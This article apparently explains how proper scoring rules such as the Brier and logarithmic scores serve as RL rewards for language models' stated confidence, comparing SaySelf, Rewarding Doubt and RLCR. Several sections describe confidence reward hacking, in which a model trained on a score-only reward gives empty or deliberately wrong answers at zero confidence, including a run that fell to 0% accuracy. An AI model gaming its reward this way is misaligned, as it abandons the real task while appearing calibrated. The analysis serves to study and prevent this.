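# Brier and logarithmic scores on stated confidence as reinforcement learning rewards

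## Stated confidence, correctness rewards and proper scoring rules

A language model that answers a question can also state how likely its answer is to be right. It samples this number like any other word, and the number tends to be too high. In the past few years, several research groups have tried to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward usually has two parts, one for a correct answer and one that scores the stated number. The score mostly comes from the statistics of forecasting, where the Brier score and the logarithmic score have been used since about 1950 to encourage forecasters to report probabilities honestly. It is less obvious that they do the same for a model that chooses its answer as well as its number.

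### What a correctness reward leaves out

Suppose a model is asked what year the Suez Canal opened, and it writes "1869" and then "70%". Its stated confidence, q, is 0.7. A grader, often a short program that compares the answer with a reference, then gives a verdict, x, of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The success probability, p, is the chance that the grader marks the given answer correct.

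That last definition sounds odd for a single finished answer, since 1869 either is the correct year or isn't. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which introduced RLCR, a method that adds a Brier score to the reward for a correct answer. They note that the chance is objectively 0 or 1, but that a predictor with limited information and computing power can still be uncertain. A workable reading is that p is a frequency, the share of questions the model gets right among all those that leave it in about this state of knowledge.

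Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the usual way to train models that reason before answering. Its reward is just the verdict x. "1869, 10%" and "1869, 99%" both receive 1, and "1871" receives 0 with either number after it. The expected reward is therefore p, whatever q is. Damani and colleagues add that a wrong answer and a refusal to answer both receive 0, so any guess with some chance of being correct has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

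The mechanics of an update show how little the stated confidence matters. The model answers the same question several times, sampling its words from its own probabilities, and each response gets a reward. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward expected on that question, to get the response's advantage. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of that response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The adjustment grows with the size of the advantage. Two such algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict rewards, and it limits how far one update can move the model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second network and compares each response's reward with those of the others sampled for the same prompt. In its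 original form, it also divides this difference by the spread of rewards within the group.

In a group of eight responses with five correct, the average reward is 0.625, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.375 and each wrong one −0.625, before any division by the spread. If one correct response ends in "10%" and another in "99%", the update makes both statements more likely, with equal weight. For a given answer, these effects on the stated confidence cancel out over many samples, leaving noise and the model's initial habits of stating confidence.

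### Two scores that reward an honest number

For stated confidence to have consequences, the reward has to depend on it. A scoring rule is a function S(q, x) that turns a stated probability q and the outcome x into a number. Some papers write scoring rules as losses, where lower is better. Here higher is better, as in Gneiting and Raftery's survey *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). Most later work cites the survey's 2007 journal version.

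If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The difference matters here because a reward that doesn't depend on q is proper but not strictly proper. Every report, honest or not, earns the same expected score. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) classify the plain correctness reward as proper only in this weak sense.

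Many sensible-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a model states confidence q and earns q if its answer is correct and 1 − q if it is wrong. When its probability of being correct is p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 1 earns 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggerated confidence.

The Brier score for a right-or-wrong outcome is −(q − x)², the squared distance between the report and what happened, with a minus sign. Its expected value is

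B(q) = −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

Differentiating with respect to q gives

B′(q) = 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q).

This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected score rises until q = p and falls afterwards. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. Expanding B(q) gives −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, so reporting q instead of p lowers the expected score by (q − p)².

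The logarithmic score is ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value and derivative are

L(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

L′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign again depends only on p − q, and the logarithmic score is strictly proper too.

The two derivatives share the factor p − q and differ in what multiplies it. For the Brier score that is a constant 2. For the logarithmic score it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which equals 4 at q = 0.5, about 11 at q = 0.9 and about 101 at q = 0.99. Near the ends of the scale the logarithmic score is very steep. With p = 0.7, four possible reports come out like this:

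| Stated confidence q | Brier, if correct | Brier, if wrong | Brier, expected | Log, if correct | Log, if wrong | Log, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | **−0.21** | −0.357 | −1.204 | **−0.611** |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

Both scores give the highest expected reward for stating the true probability of being correct. If that probability is 0.7, stated confidences of 0.5 and 0.9 earn the same expected reward under the Brier score, because each is off by 0.2. Under the logarithmic score, overstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.154, nearly twice the 0.082 lost by understating it by 0.2.

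The two scores differ most in the last row. A model that says 100% and is right 70% of the time loses 0.09 more per question under the Brier score than if it had said 70%. Under the logarithmic score its average loss is infinite, and this would be true even at p = 0.999, because any chance of an infinite loss makes the average infinite. A forecaster who says 100% only when the event is certain never incurs that loss, but in practice people and models do say 100% and turn out wrong. In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, Greenberg (2018) wanted a finite floor under the score for an app that trains people's judgment, so that one very bad prediction could not make all of a user's other predictions irrelevant.

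There are other strictly proper rules besides the Brier and logarithmic scores. Gneiting and Raftery rigorously state a result, which they trace to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971), that describes all of them apart from some technical exceptions. Each rule corresponds to a strictly convex curve G (one that bends upward everywhere) over the interval from 0 to 1. If the true probability is p and the report is q, the expected score is the height at p of the tangent to G at q. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below it except where they touch, so the expected score is highest only when q equals p, which proves that every such rule is strictly proper.

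The curve shows what an honest forecaster earns on average when the true chance is p. For any reward that depends on stated confidence, we call this average the honest expected reward, W(p). For the Brier score alone, W(p) = −p(1 − p), which gives the table's value of −0.21 at p = 0.7. For the logarithmic score alone, W(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The correctness reward has W(p) = p, a straight line. A straight line is its own tangent everywhere, which also shows why stated confidence doesn't affect the expected correctness reward.

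### Calibration error and AUROC

A scoring rule assigns a score to each answer separately. Researchers mostly judge a trained model by two summaries over many answers, which can lead to very different conclusions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely stated confidence matches the observed frequency of correct answers. To compute it, researchers group answers into bins by stated confidence; Damani and colleagues use ten bins. ECE is the average absolute gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A perfect score is 0. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as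 half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random confidence gives 0.5.

Here are three imaginary models, each with six right answers out of ten:

| Model | What it states | ECE | AUROC | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 80% on five answers, four of them right; 40% on the other five, two of them right | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| C | 95% on all six right answers, 85% on all four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

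Model A has no calibration error, but its stated confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, which gives the score of 0.5. Model C ranks its answers perfectly, but the answers it gives 85% confidence are all wrong. Only the last column, the Brier score without its minus sign, reflects both problems. It puts B ahead of A because B tells right answers from wrong ones, and it puts C last because C's confidence is inflated.

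Forecasters have long known about model A. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster commits to the extreme categories. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about climatological forecasts, which repeat the long-run average for the date. These forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely to be very informative about any particular day.

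Language models produce similar cases. Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train a model on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the needed paragraphs missing. After training, they asked the model for its confidence. It answered 63% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.37, an average squared error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores.

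They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to predict whether each answer was right. The probe lowered ECE substantially, to 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55, and its squared error of 0.24 was no better than the 0.233 from stating 63% confidence after every answer. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

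### Forecasters who cannot touch the outcome

Glenn Brier, of the United States Weather Bureau, wanted a verification scheme that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way". A bad scheme leads forecasters to predict whatever scores well instead of what they think will happen. His original formula adds up squared errors over all categories, both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the score of the version used here. His worked example has ten forecasts for ten occasions, three of them rainy. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored a slightly worse 0.44. The difference is twice the square of 0.1, the gap between 20% and the 30% frequency of rain. The actual forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19.

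Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) applied the same idea to educational testing. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, they looked for ways to score students' stated probabilities so that a student gets the highest expected score only by reporting honest degrees of belief. Half of the paper covers tests that print the possible answers, and the other half covers tests where students must supply the answer themselves. They found that the second kind needs a minor modification to the scoring system, which Tan and colleagues describe as a constant bonus when the correct answer is among those the student gives. Language-model researchers arrived at a reward close to this one nearly sixty years later.

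The modification is necessary because the standard theory takes the event as given. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes McCarthy's 1956 statement of this assumption: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is whoever pays for the forecast. Weather forecasters meet this assumption because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

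Properness does not guarantee honesty when a forecast can affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study such forecasts, as when a newspaper predicts a bank run and its readers withdraw their money. They prove that for any strictly proper rule there are situations in which the report with the highest expected score is not one the forecaster would believe after making it, even though an honest report exists. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, similarly finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter experts from manipulating the outcome of yes-or-no events. Boeken and colleagues find that a correct forecast exists if the forecaster instead states the chance of the outcome given whatever carries the forecast's influence. But the classical scores generally fail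 to elicit that forecast, because the forecaster can still affect which condition occurs.

Unlike the newspaper's number, a language model's stated confidence does not affect the outcome it is scored on. In RLCR, for instance, the model writes its answer before its confidence, so the grader's verdict on "1869" is the same whether the model then states 70% or 99%. Both derivations above therefore hold exactly for any fixed answer, and the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its honest confidence.

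But the model also wrote the answer. If it had written "1871" or "I don't know", its stated confidence q would have been about a different event, with a different probability p. A weather forecaster in the same position would be able to control whether it rains. Properness determines the best q for a given p, but not which p the model should aim for.

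## Rewarding only the confidence score

The most direct way to train stated confidence is to use a scoring rule as the whole reward, with no separate reward for a correct answer. SaySelf did this with a Brier score in 2024, and Rewarding Doubt did it with a logarithmic score in 2025. Both made stated confidence more informative without much change in accuracy. But this reward is highest when the model is certain whether the grader will mark its answer correct, and the easiest way to be certain is to give an answer that is sure to be wrong and state zero confidence in it. How much this matters in practice depends on which words of the response the reward trains.

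### SaySelf

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models in two stages to give an answer, a short explanation of what they were unsure about, and a confidence from 1 to 10. They presented the method at EMNLP 2024, a conference on language processing.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate prepared examples. Xu and colleagues took 90,000 questions from HotpotQA and sampled 100 responses to each from the model itself. They grouped responses with similar meanings, kept a correct one as the target answer, and used the size of its group as the target confidence. If 62 of the 100 responses fell in that group, the target was 6. GPT-4 then compared responses from different groups and wrote the explanation in the first person, as if it were the model. They dropped questions with no correct response, so the training data contained no examples of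 low confidence in a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues note that fine-tuning alone tends to produce much the same confidence for every answer, so they added a second stage.

That stage is reinforcement learning with PPO and the reward

R = 1 − 2(x − q)².

Here x is 1 if the reference answer appears in the response, and q is the stated confidence rescaled to 0–1. At full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Any answer at q = 0.5 earns 0.5. This is the Brier score doubled and shifted up by 1, and neither change affects the best q. The leading 1 doesn't reward correctness, because wrong answers get it too.

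On Mistral-7B, the second stage raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.72 on HotpotQA and by 0.02 to 0.14 on the other five test sets. Accuracy fell on three sets, including HotpotQA, where it dropped from 37.1% to 35.9%, and rose on the other three.

The calibration results are harder to interpret because the ECE that Xu and colleagues report is, by their formula, the average of |x − q| over individual answers, with no bins. This measure penalizes honest confidence reports. If p = 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an expected gap of 0.48, while reporting 1 gives 0.40. Reinforcement learning lowered the measure on HotpotQA from 0.370 to 0.356, but a model with the same accuracy that always stated zero confidence would have scored 0.359. The AUROC gains are much better evidence that the second stage was useful.

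### Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, used the logarithmic score. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the reward function divides this by ten to get q. A correct answer earns ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q).

This scale makes the infinite penalty a practical problem, because "10" means q = 1 and a wrong answer then earns ln 0. Before training, the model mostly stated 8 or above and was wrong on more than a third of questions. A single infinite penalty in a batch would make the average reward infinite too, and the advantages computed from it would be meaningless. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore clip q to lie between ε and 1 − ε, with ε = 0.001. A wrong answer at "10" then earns ln 0.001, or about −6.9. (The formula printed in their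 appendix puts the limit on the wrong end for incorrect answers and would still give ln 0 there. The main text describes clipping at both ends, which is presumably what they ran.)

They argue that clipping has little effect on the incentives if ε is small, since it only makes the model indifferent between reports closer to 0 or 1 than ε. On an eleven-point scale, though, ε also determines how sure the model must be before "10" is worth stating. Moving from "9" to "10" gains ln 0.999 − ln 0.9 ≈ 0.104 if the answer is correct and loses ln 0.1 − ln 0.001 ≈ 4.605 if it is wrong. The two balance at

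p = 4.605 / (4.605 + 0.104) ≈ 0.978.

A model maximizing this reward reports "10" only when its chance of being right is above 97.8%. If ε were one in a million, the threshold would be about 99.1%. Under a Brier score it would be 95%, halfway between the two reports.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1. If they use one linear formula for all outcomes, the same stated confidence still earns the highest expected reward. A response in the wrong format earns −3, less than any properly formatted response, so the model can't gain by leaving out its confidence.

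The most important design choice is to apply the PPO update only to the confidence tokens (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time). The model first writes its answer. The training code then treats the question and answer as fixed input and has the model generate its confidence in a separate step, so the reward never makes one answer more likely than another.

The main run used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with a reference answer, measured by F1 score, exceeded 0.5. Training lasted two passes through the data and took seven days on one Nvidia A40 graphics card. The results on TriviaQA were:

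| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, no training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Self-consistency (agreement among ten samples) | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Probe trained on the model's internal activations | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

The probe has a slightly lower ECE, but Rewarding Doubt is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding Doubt also needs only a few extra tokens per answer, while self-consistency needs ten full attempts. LACIE, an earlier method that trains a model's expressions of confidence against a simulated listener, has a reported ECE of 0.12 and AUROC of 0.72.

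Calibration improved on four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, though less evenly. ECE fell to 0.026 on Llama-3.1-8B but only to 0.148 on Qwen-2.5-3B, where it had started at 0.533. The probe had a lower ECE on all four.

The gains from training on TriviaQA partly carried over to other kinds of questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE didn't improve (0.28 before training, 0.29 after). Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a model on QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, and had it state a confidence after each one. ECE on QAMPARI fell from 0.53 to 0.08 according to one of their tables and to 0.11 according to another.

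### Why a wrong answer can earn more

If the reward also trains the answer, rather than taking it as given, the relevant quantity is the honest expected reward W(p). This is −p(1 − p) for the Brier score, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for the logarithmic score, and 1 − 2p(1 − p) for SaySelf's reward.

| Success probability p | Brier | SaySelf | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.82 | −0.325 |
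| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.58 | −0.611 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.58 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.82 | −0.325 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each column is the same read from the top or from the bottom. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with q = 0, earns 0 under the Brier score. An honest answer with a 90% chance of being right earns −0.09. Under the logarithmic score the comparison is 0 against −0.325. (With Rewarding Doubt's clipping, the certainly wrong answer earns −0.001 before rescaling, which makes no real difference.)

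For a model that chooses its answers, a sensible requirement is that W(p) never falls as p rises, so that a likelier answer never earns less. All three rewards violate this best-answer condition when p is below 0.5. The slope of W is 2p − 1 for the Brier score and ln(p/(1 − p)) for the logarithmic score, and both are negative there. Other proper scores that treat right and wrong symmetrically have the same problem, because W is then a symmetric convex curve, which is highest at both ends.

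Suppose a model gives one option in a multiple-choice question a 70% chance of being correct and each of the other three 10%. Under the Brier score, choosing the likely option and reporting 70% earns −0.21 on average, while choosing one of the others and reporting 10% earns −0.09. An empty answer with zero confidence earns 0 on any question. A correct answer given with certainty also earns 0, but the model can be certain only on questions it finds easy. The stated confidence is honest in every case, yet the model can earn more by giving an answer it expects to be wrong. Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking, and they classify both the Brier score and the logarithmic score as vulnerable to it when used alone.

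### A Brier-only reward on the whole response

In an appendix to their RLCR paper, Damani and colleagues took their RLVR model, which had 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA, and continued training it with a Brier score as the only reward. One run trained the entire response (the reasoning, answer, uncertainty analysis and confidence), and the other trained only the uncertainty analysis and confidence.

| What the Brier-only reward trained | Accuracy | AUROC | Average squared error | ECE |
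|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.00% | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Analysis and confidence only | 62.0% | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| For comparison: RLCR, whole response | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The first model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its calibration scores were perfect, and its AUROC was undefined because there were no correct answers to compare with the wrong ones. Its average accuracy on six datasets it had not trained on was also 0.00. Damani and colleagues describe this as essentially the optimal policy for the reward. They add that a penalty for moving away from the starting model might slow the collapse, but the reward would still push accuracy down.

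A small example shows how such a collapse can start. Suppose the model answers a question eight times. Five responses are correct and two are wrong, all at 70% confidence, and one is empty with a confidence of 0. The Brier reward is −0.09 for each correct response, −0.49 for each wrong one and 0 for the empty one, averaging about −0.18. Relative to that average, each correct response has an advantage of about 0.09 and the empty one has an advantage of about 0.18. The update makes both kinds more likely, but it reinforces the empty response twice as strongly as each correct one. Later, six of the eight responses might be empty and the other two correct at 70% confidence. The average is now −0.0225, so the correct responses have a negative advantage and the update makes them less likely.

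SaySelf's reward has the same incentive, and Xu and colleagues don't describe separating the answer from the confidence during training. Yet the model's accuracy barely changed. One likely reason is that training can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes samples, and the first stage had taught this model to imitate correct answers. Training was also short, at roughly an hour for both stages. Damani and colleagues suggest that larger models are more likely to exploit such a reward.

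A comparison in the SaySelf paper may show a mild version of the effect. Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler reward that gives q for a correct answer and −q for a wrong one. This is not a proper score, because its expected value is (2p − 1)q, so the best report is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below. But its highest expected reward never falls as p rises. It is 0 up to p = 0.5 and 2p − 1 beyond that. The confidence of the model trained this way barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.51 on HotpotQA, but the model was more accurate than SaySelf on five of the six test sets, by 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. These are small differences between averages of three runs, so they are only weak evidence that the Brier reward reduced accuracy.

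### What fixing the answer does

Restricting the update to the confidence tokens prevents the collapse for a reason that is visible in the mathematics of the update. Write π(a) for the probability that the model gives answer a, including any reasoning before it, and π(q | a) for the probability that it then states confidence q. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO adjust the parameters roughly in the direction

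average of R × [∇ ln π(a) + ∇ ln π(q | a)],

where R is the reward and ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a quantity increases fastest as the parameters change. The first term makes answers with high rewards more likely. Under a score-only reward, those are the answers whose verdict is easy to predict, including the ones that are sure to be wrong. The second term makes well-scored confidence more likely after a given answer. Restricting the update removes the first term and keeps the second.

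Like a weather forecaster, the model can then choose only q, and its best choice is q = p. Accuracy can still drift slightly because the same parameters produce the answer and the confidence, but the reward gives the model no incentive to lower it. In Rewarding Doubt, accuracy on TriviaQA went from 63.10% to 63.09%, and the largest drop on any of the other four models was from 66.6% to 65.0%.

Rewarding only the confidence score can't improve the model's answers or teach it to reason differently before it answers. Accuracy has to come from earlier training, as it did in Damani and colleagues' experiment. Any later training that changes the answers also changes the success probabilities that the model has learned to report.

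The confidence in Damani and colleagues' restricted run was also less informative than its ECE of 0.08 suggests. Its squared error of 0.24 is what a model with 62% accuracy would get by stating 62% every time, and its AUROC of 0.53 is close to chance, so the model had mostly learned its average accuracy. Damani and colleagues offer two possible explanations but tested neither. The RLVR model may have been a poor starting point, perhaps because its outputs had become less varied, or training answers and confidence together may give the model signals that reinforce each other. Rewarding Doubt reached an AUROC of 0.86 with fixed answers, so fixing the answers doesn't by itself prevent informative confidence. The two experiments differ in too many other ways (the questions, the starting model, the scoring rule and the training algorithm) to show which difference caused the gap in AUROC.

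Some later methods keep both terms of the update but use separate advantages for the answer and the confidence. RLCR trains the whole response with a single reward. For this to be safe, the reward for a correct answer must outweigh the score a model can get by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

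## When a combined reward favours the best answer

Suppose a model receives λ for a correct answer plus a proper score on its stated confidence q. This reward should meet two conditions. For any given answer, the expected reward should be highest when q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. Between two answers, the likelier one should never have the lower expected reward. Any proper score meets the first condition, however the two parts are weighted. The second depends on the weights, and if correctness has too little weight, the model can get a higher reward by giving an answer it knows to be wrong.

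### Honest confidence with a correctness reward

The expected reward of an answer with success probability p is

λp + p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

Once the model has written its answer, λp does not depend on the stated confidence q. The total is therefore highest at the same q as the score alone, which is q = p.

This argument fails if the reward for a correct answer depends on q. Suppose a designer, to encourage confident correct answers, rewards each one with q instead of a flat 1, on top of the Brier score. The expected reward is then pq − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², and its slope in q is 3p − 2q. It peaks at q = 1.5p, or at q = 1 if p is above two thirds. A model with a 60% chance of being right would learn to state 90%. The reward for correct answers can vary with q without causing this overconfidence only if the reward for wrong answers varies to match.

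### How much a correct answer must be worth

RLCR uses the reward x − (q − x)². Since x is 0 or 1, x² equals x, and the reward simplifies to 2qx − q². A correct answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². On average the model earns

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best report is q = p, and the expected reward for reporting honestly is W(p) = p², which increases with p over the whole range from 0 to 1. In the multiple-choice question with one option at 70% and three at 10%, the Brier score alone gives a higher expected reward for choosing an unlikely option. With the correctness reward added, the expected reward is 0.49 for the likely option and 0.01 for each of the others.

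For other weights, take the reward λx − k(q − x)². Its honest expected reward is

W(p) = λp − kp(1 − p),

with slope λ − k + 2kp. The slope is smallest at p = 0, where it equals λ − k. So W never falls if and only if λ is at least k. Here are some values with λ = 1:

| Success probability p | Correctness only (k = 0) | RLCR (k = 1) | Double Brier weight (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
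| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 2 and λ = 1, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.08 on average, while an empty answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model therefore scores better by giving up whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right, and answering properly otherwise. In general, this threshold is 1 − λ/k. A k slightly above the limit affects only the hardest questions, since with k = 1.1 and λ = 1 the model gains by giving up only when its chance is below about 9%.

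RLCR's weights are exactly at the limit. A model gains nothing by giving up, but it also gains very little by trying a nearly hopeless question. Raising an answer's chance of being correct from 0 to 10% adds 0.01 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the plain correctness reward, each improvement would add 0.10. With half the weight on the Brier term, they would add 0.055 and 0.135. Anyone who cares mostly about hard questions has some reason to set k below λ, though this weakens the penalty for misstated confidence.

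The best-answer condition depends only on the ratio of λ to k. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the condition, and neither does adding a bonus that every properly formatted response receives.

### The RLCR theorem

Damani and colleagues prove that the RLCR reward has both properties and then extend the result to other proper scoring rules. They write scoring rules as losses. Let ℓ(q, x) be such a loss, so that the reward is λx − ℓ(q, x). Their theorem is that the best-answer condition holds if and only if

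ℓ(p, 1) − ℓ(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p between 0 and 1.

The left side is how much more the scoring rule penalizes a correct answer than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. It is positive when confidence is low. With q = 0.1, for instance, the Brier loss is 0.81 for a correct answer and 0.01 for a wrong one. If the reward for being correct is less than the difference of 0.80, a wrong answer earns more in total.

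The proof starts from the honest expected reward,

W(p) = λp − pℓ(p, 1) − (1 − p)ℓ(p, 0).

As p changes, W changes for two reasons: the chance of being correct changes, and so does the report. Differentiating gives

W′(p) = λ − ℓ(p, 1) + ℓ(p, 0) − [pℓ′(p, 1) + (1 − p)ℓ′(p, 0)],

where ℓ′ is the derivative with respect to the report. The bracket is the rate at which the expected loss changes when the model moves its report slightly away from p. Because the rule is proper, the expected loss is lowest at p, and this rate is zero. That leaves

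W′(p) = λ − [ℓ(p, 1) − ℓ(p, 0)],

which is never negative exactly when the condition holds. (The proof printed in the paper's appendix has a plus sign where the definition of W needs a minus, and its final expression for the slope leaves out λ and has the remaining terms the wrong way round. The theorem itself is correct.)

For the Brier score, the difference in losses is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is largest at p = 0, where it equals 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. Damani and colleagues also mention the spherical score, another proper rule. At confidence q, its loss is −q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a correct answer and −(1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a wrong one. At q = 0 these are 0 and −1, so λ must again be at least 1. For the logarithmic score, the difference grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough.

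### Payoffs that depend on confidence

The theorem covers a fixed correctness reward plus a score. Tan and colleagues start from something more general, a payoff f(q) for a correct answer and a payoff g(q) for a wrong one, both smooth functions of the stated confidence. For RLCR, f(q) = 2q − q² and g(q) = −q². The honest expected reward is pf(p) + (1 − p)g(p), and the same differentiation gives

W′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

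We can show this without calculus. At a fixed stated confidence q, the expected reward is g(q) + p[f(q) − g(q)], a straight line in p with slope f(q) − g(q). Honest reporting maximises the expected reward, so W(p) is the height of the highest of these lines at p. If correct answers never earn less than wrong ones at the same stated confidence, none of the lines slopes downward, so W can't fall as p rises.

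Under a proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so f − g is smallest at zero confidence. The best-answer condition therefore holds if and only if f(0) ≥ g(0), which means that at zero confidence a correct answer must receive at least as much reward as a wrong one. (If either function isn't defined at zero, the test uses its limit there.) For the reward λx − k(q − x)², f(0) = λ − k and g(0) = 0, so the condition is again λ ≥ k.

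Because the test is at zero confidence, the designer can make the penalty for wrong answers at high confidence as large as they like, or even unlimited, as long as the two payoffs keep the rule proper.

Tan and colleagues also describe every pair of payoffs that passes. If the honest report is best, then pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0, so f′(p)/(1 − p) and −g′(p)/p are equal. Call their common value v(p), which is the negative of the quantity Tan and colleagues use. v can't be negative, but a designer can otherwise choose any continuous function that doesn't grow so fast near zero that the payoffs become infinite there. The payoff for correct answers then rises with confidence q at the rate (1 − q)v(q), and the payoff for wrong ones falls at the rate qv(q). The starting values only need to satisfy f(0) ≥ g(0). If v is positive everywhere, honesty is the only best report, and a likelier answer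 always earns strictly more.

For RLCR, v is 2 at every confidence. This is the constant that multiplies p − q in the derivative of the Brier score, because v sets how steeply the expected reward drops when the model misstates its confidence.

The same rewards are easier to picture using a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed to discourage guessing. A correct answer earns 1, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold announced in advance. A wrong answer loses 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. Answering has a positive expected value only when p is above t.

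Stating a confidence of q is like submitting the answer to every quiz with a threshold below q and leaving the others blank. If the threshold t is random with density 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds are more common, a correct answer earns 2q − q² on average and a wrong one earns −q², which is exactly the RLCR reward. An answer more likely to be correct has a higher expected score in each quiz the model enters, and the answer makes no difference in the quizzes it skips, so a worse answer can never help. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting both requirements is a weighted sum of such quiz scores plus fixed amounts for correct and wrong answers, with the amount for correct answers at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

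Tan and colleagues show that on a limited scale, such as Rewarding Doubt's whole numbers from 0 to 10, the best report is one of the two allowed values on either side of p. The straight-line argument still works because W is still the highest of a set of lines that don't slope downward, but W can have flat stretches. Under RLCR on an eleven-point scale, stating 10% earns 0.2p − 0.01 on average, which is positive only when p is above 5%. Below that, the best report is 0, so an answer with a 4% chance of being right earns no more than an empty one.

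### Lowering the chance of success on purpose

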